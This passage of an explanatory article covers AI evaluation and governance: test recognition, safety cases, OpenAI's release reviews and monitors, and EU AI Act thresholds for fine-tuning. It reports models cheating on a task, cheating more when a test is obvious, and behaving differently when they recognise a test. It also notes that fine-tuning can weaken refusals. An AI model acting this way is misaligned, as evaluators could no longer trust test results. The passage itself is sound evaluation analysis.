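| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

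The newer model cheated less with or without the line that made the test obvious, but the line widened the gap between the models from 23 points to 46. A company that compared the two only in an obvious test would have greatly overestimated the improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task chosen because it was likely to show an effect.

A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. This is probably a minor problem when the task is to apologize for a late parcel, since the model has little reason to write a different apology in a test. Safety prompts are easier to recognize and give a model more reason to behave well. Replaying real conversations makes a test less obvious, which is one advantage of OpenAI's simulated deployments. Monitoring after release provides a further check.

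### What developers and the law now require

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that reaching the same rigor for AI will be hard. In such a document, a win rate over the previous model could support a claim that the new model is more useful, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the new model is safe.

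OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. Before employees use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and examines the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models. OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is OpenAI's own account of its reviews, but it does require a model to meet an absolute standard before release.

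Some deployment decisions are now subject to law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law or that the European Union's AI Act classes as general-purpose models with systemic risk. Most companies that fine-tune a model are far from either category, but they may still wonder who is responsible for the result.

The European Commission addressed that question in guidelines published in July 2025. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For models without systemic risk, the company's duties as provider, such as documenting the new training data, then cover only the modification.

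Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that threshold. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If training the original model took 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³, nearly 70,000 times what the fine-tuning uses. The customer-service company would therefore not become the model's provider, although other parts of the AI Act may apply to the assistant it offers the public.

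A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the computing power used for fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much the model's safety has changed. The original developer tested the model before that training, so unless the company deploying the fine-tuned model runs its own safety tests, nobody will have tested the version its customers use.
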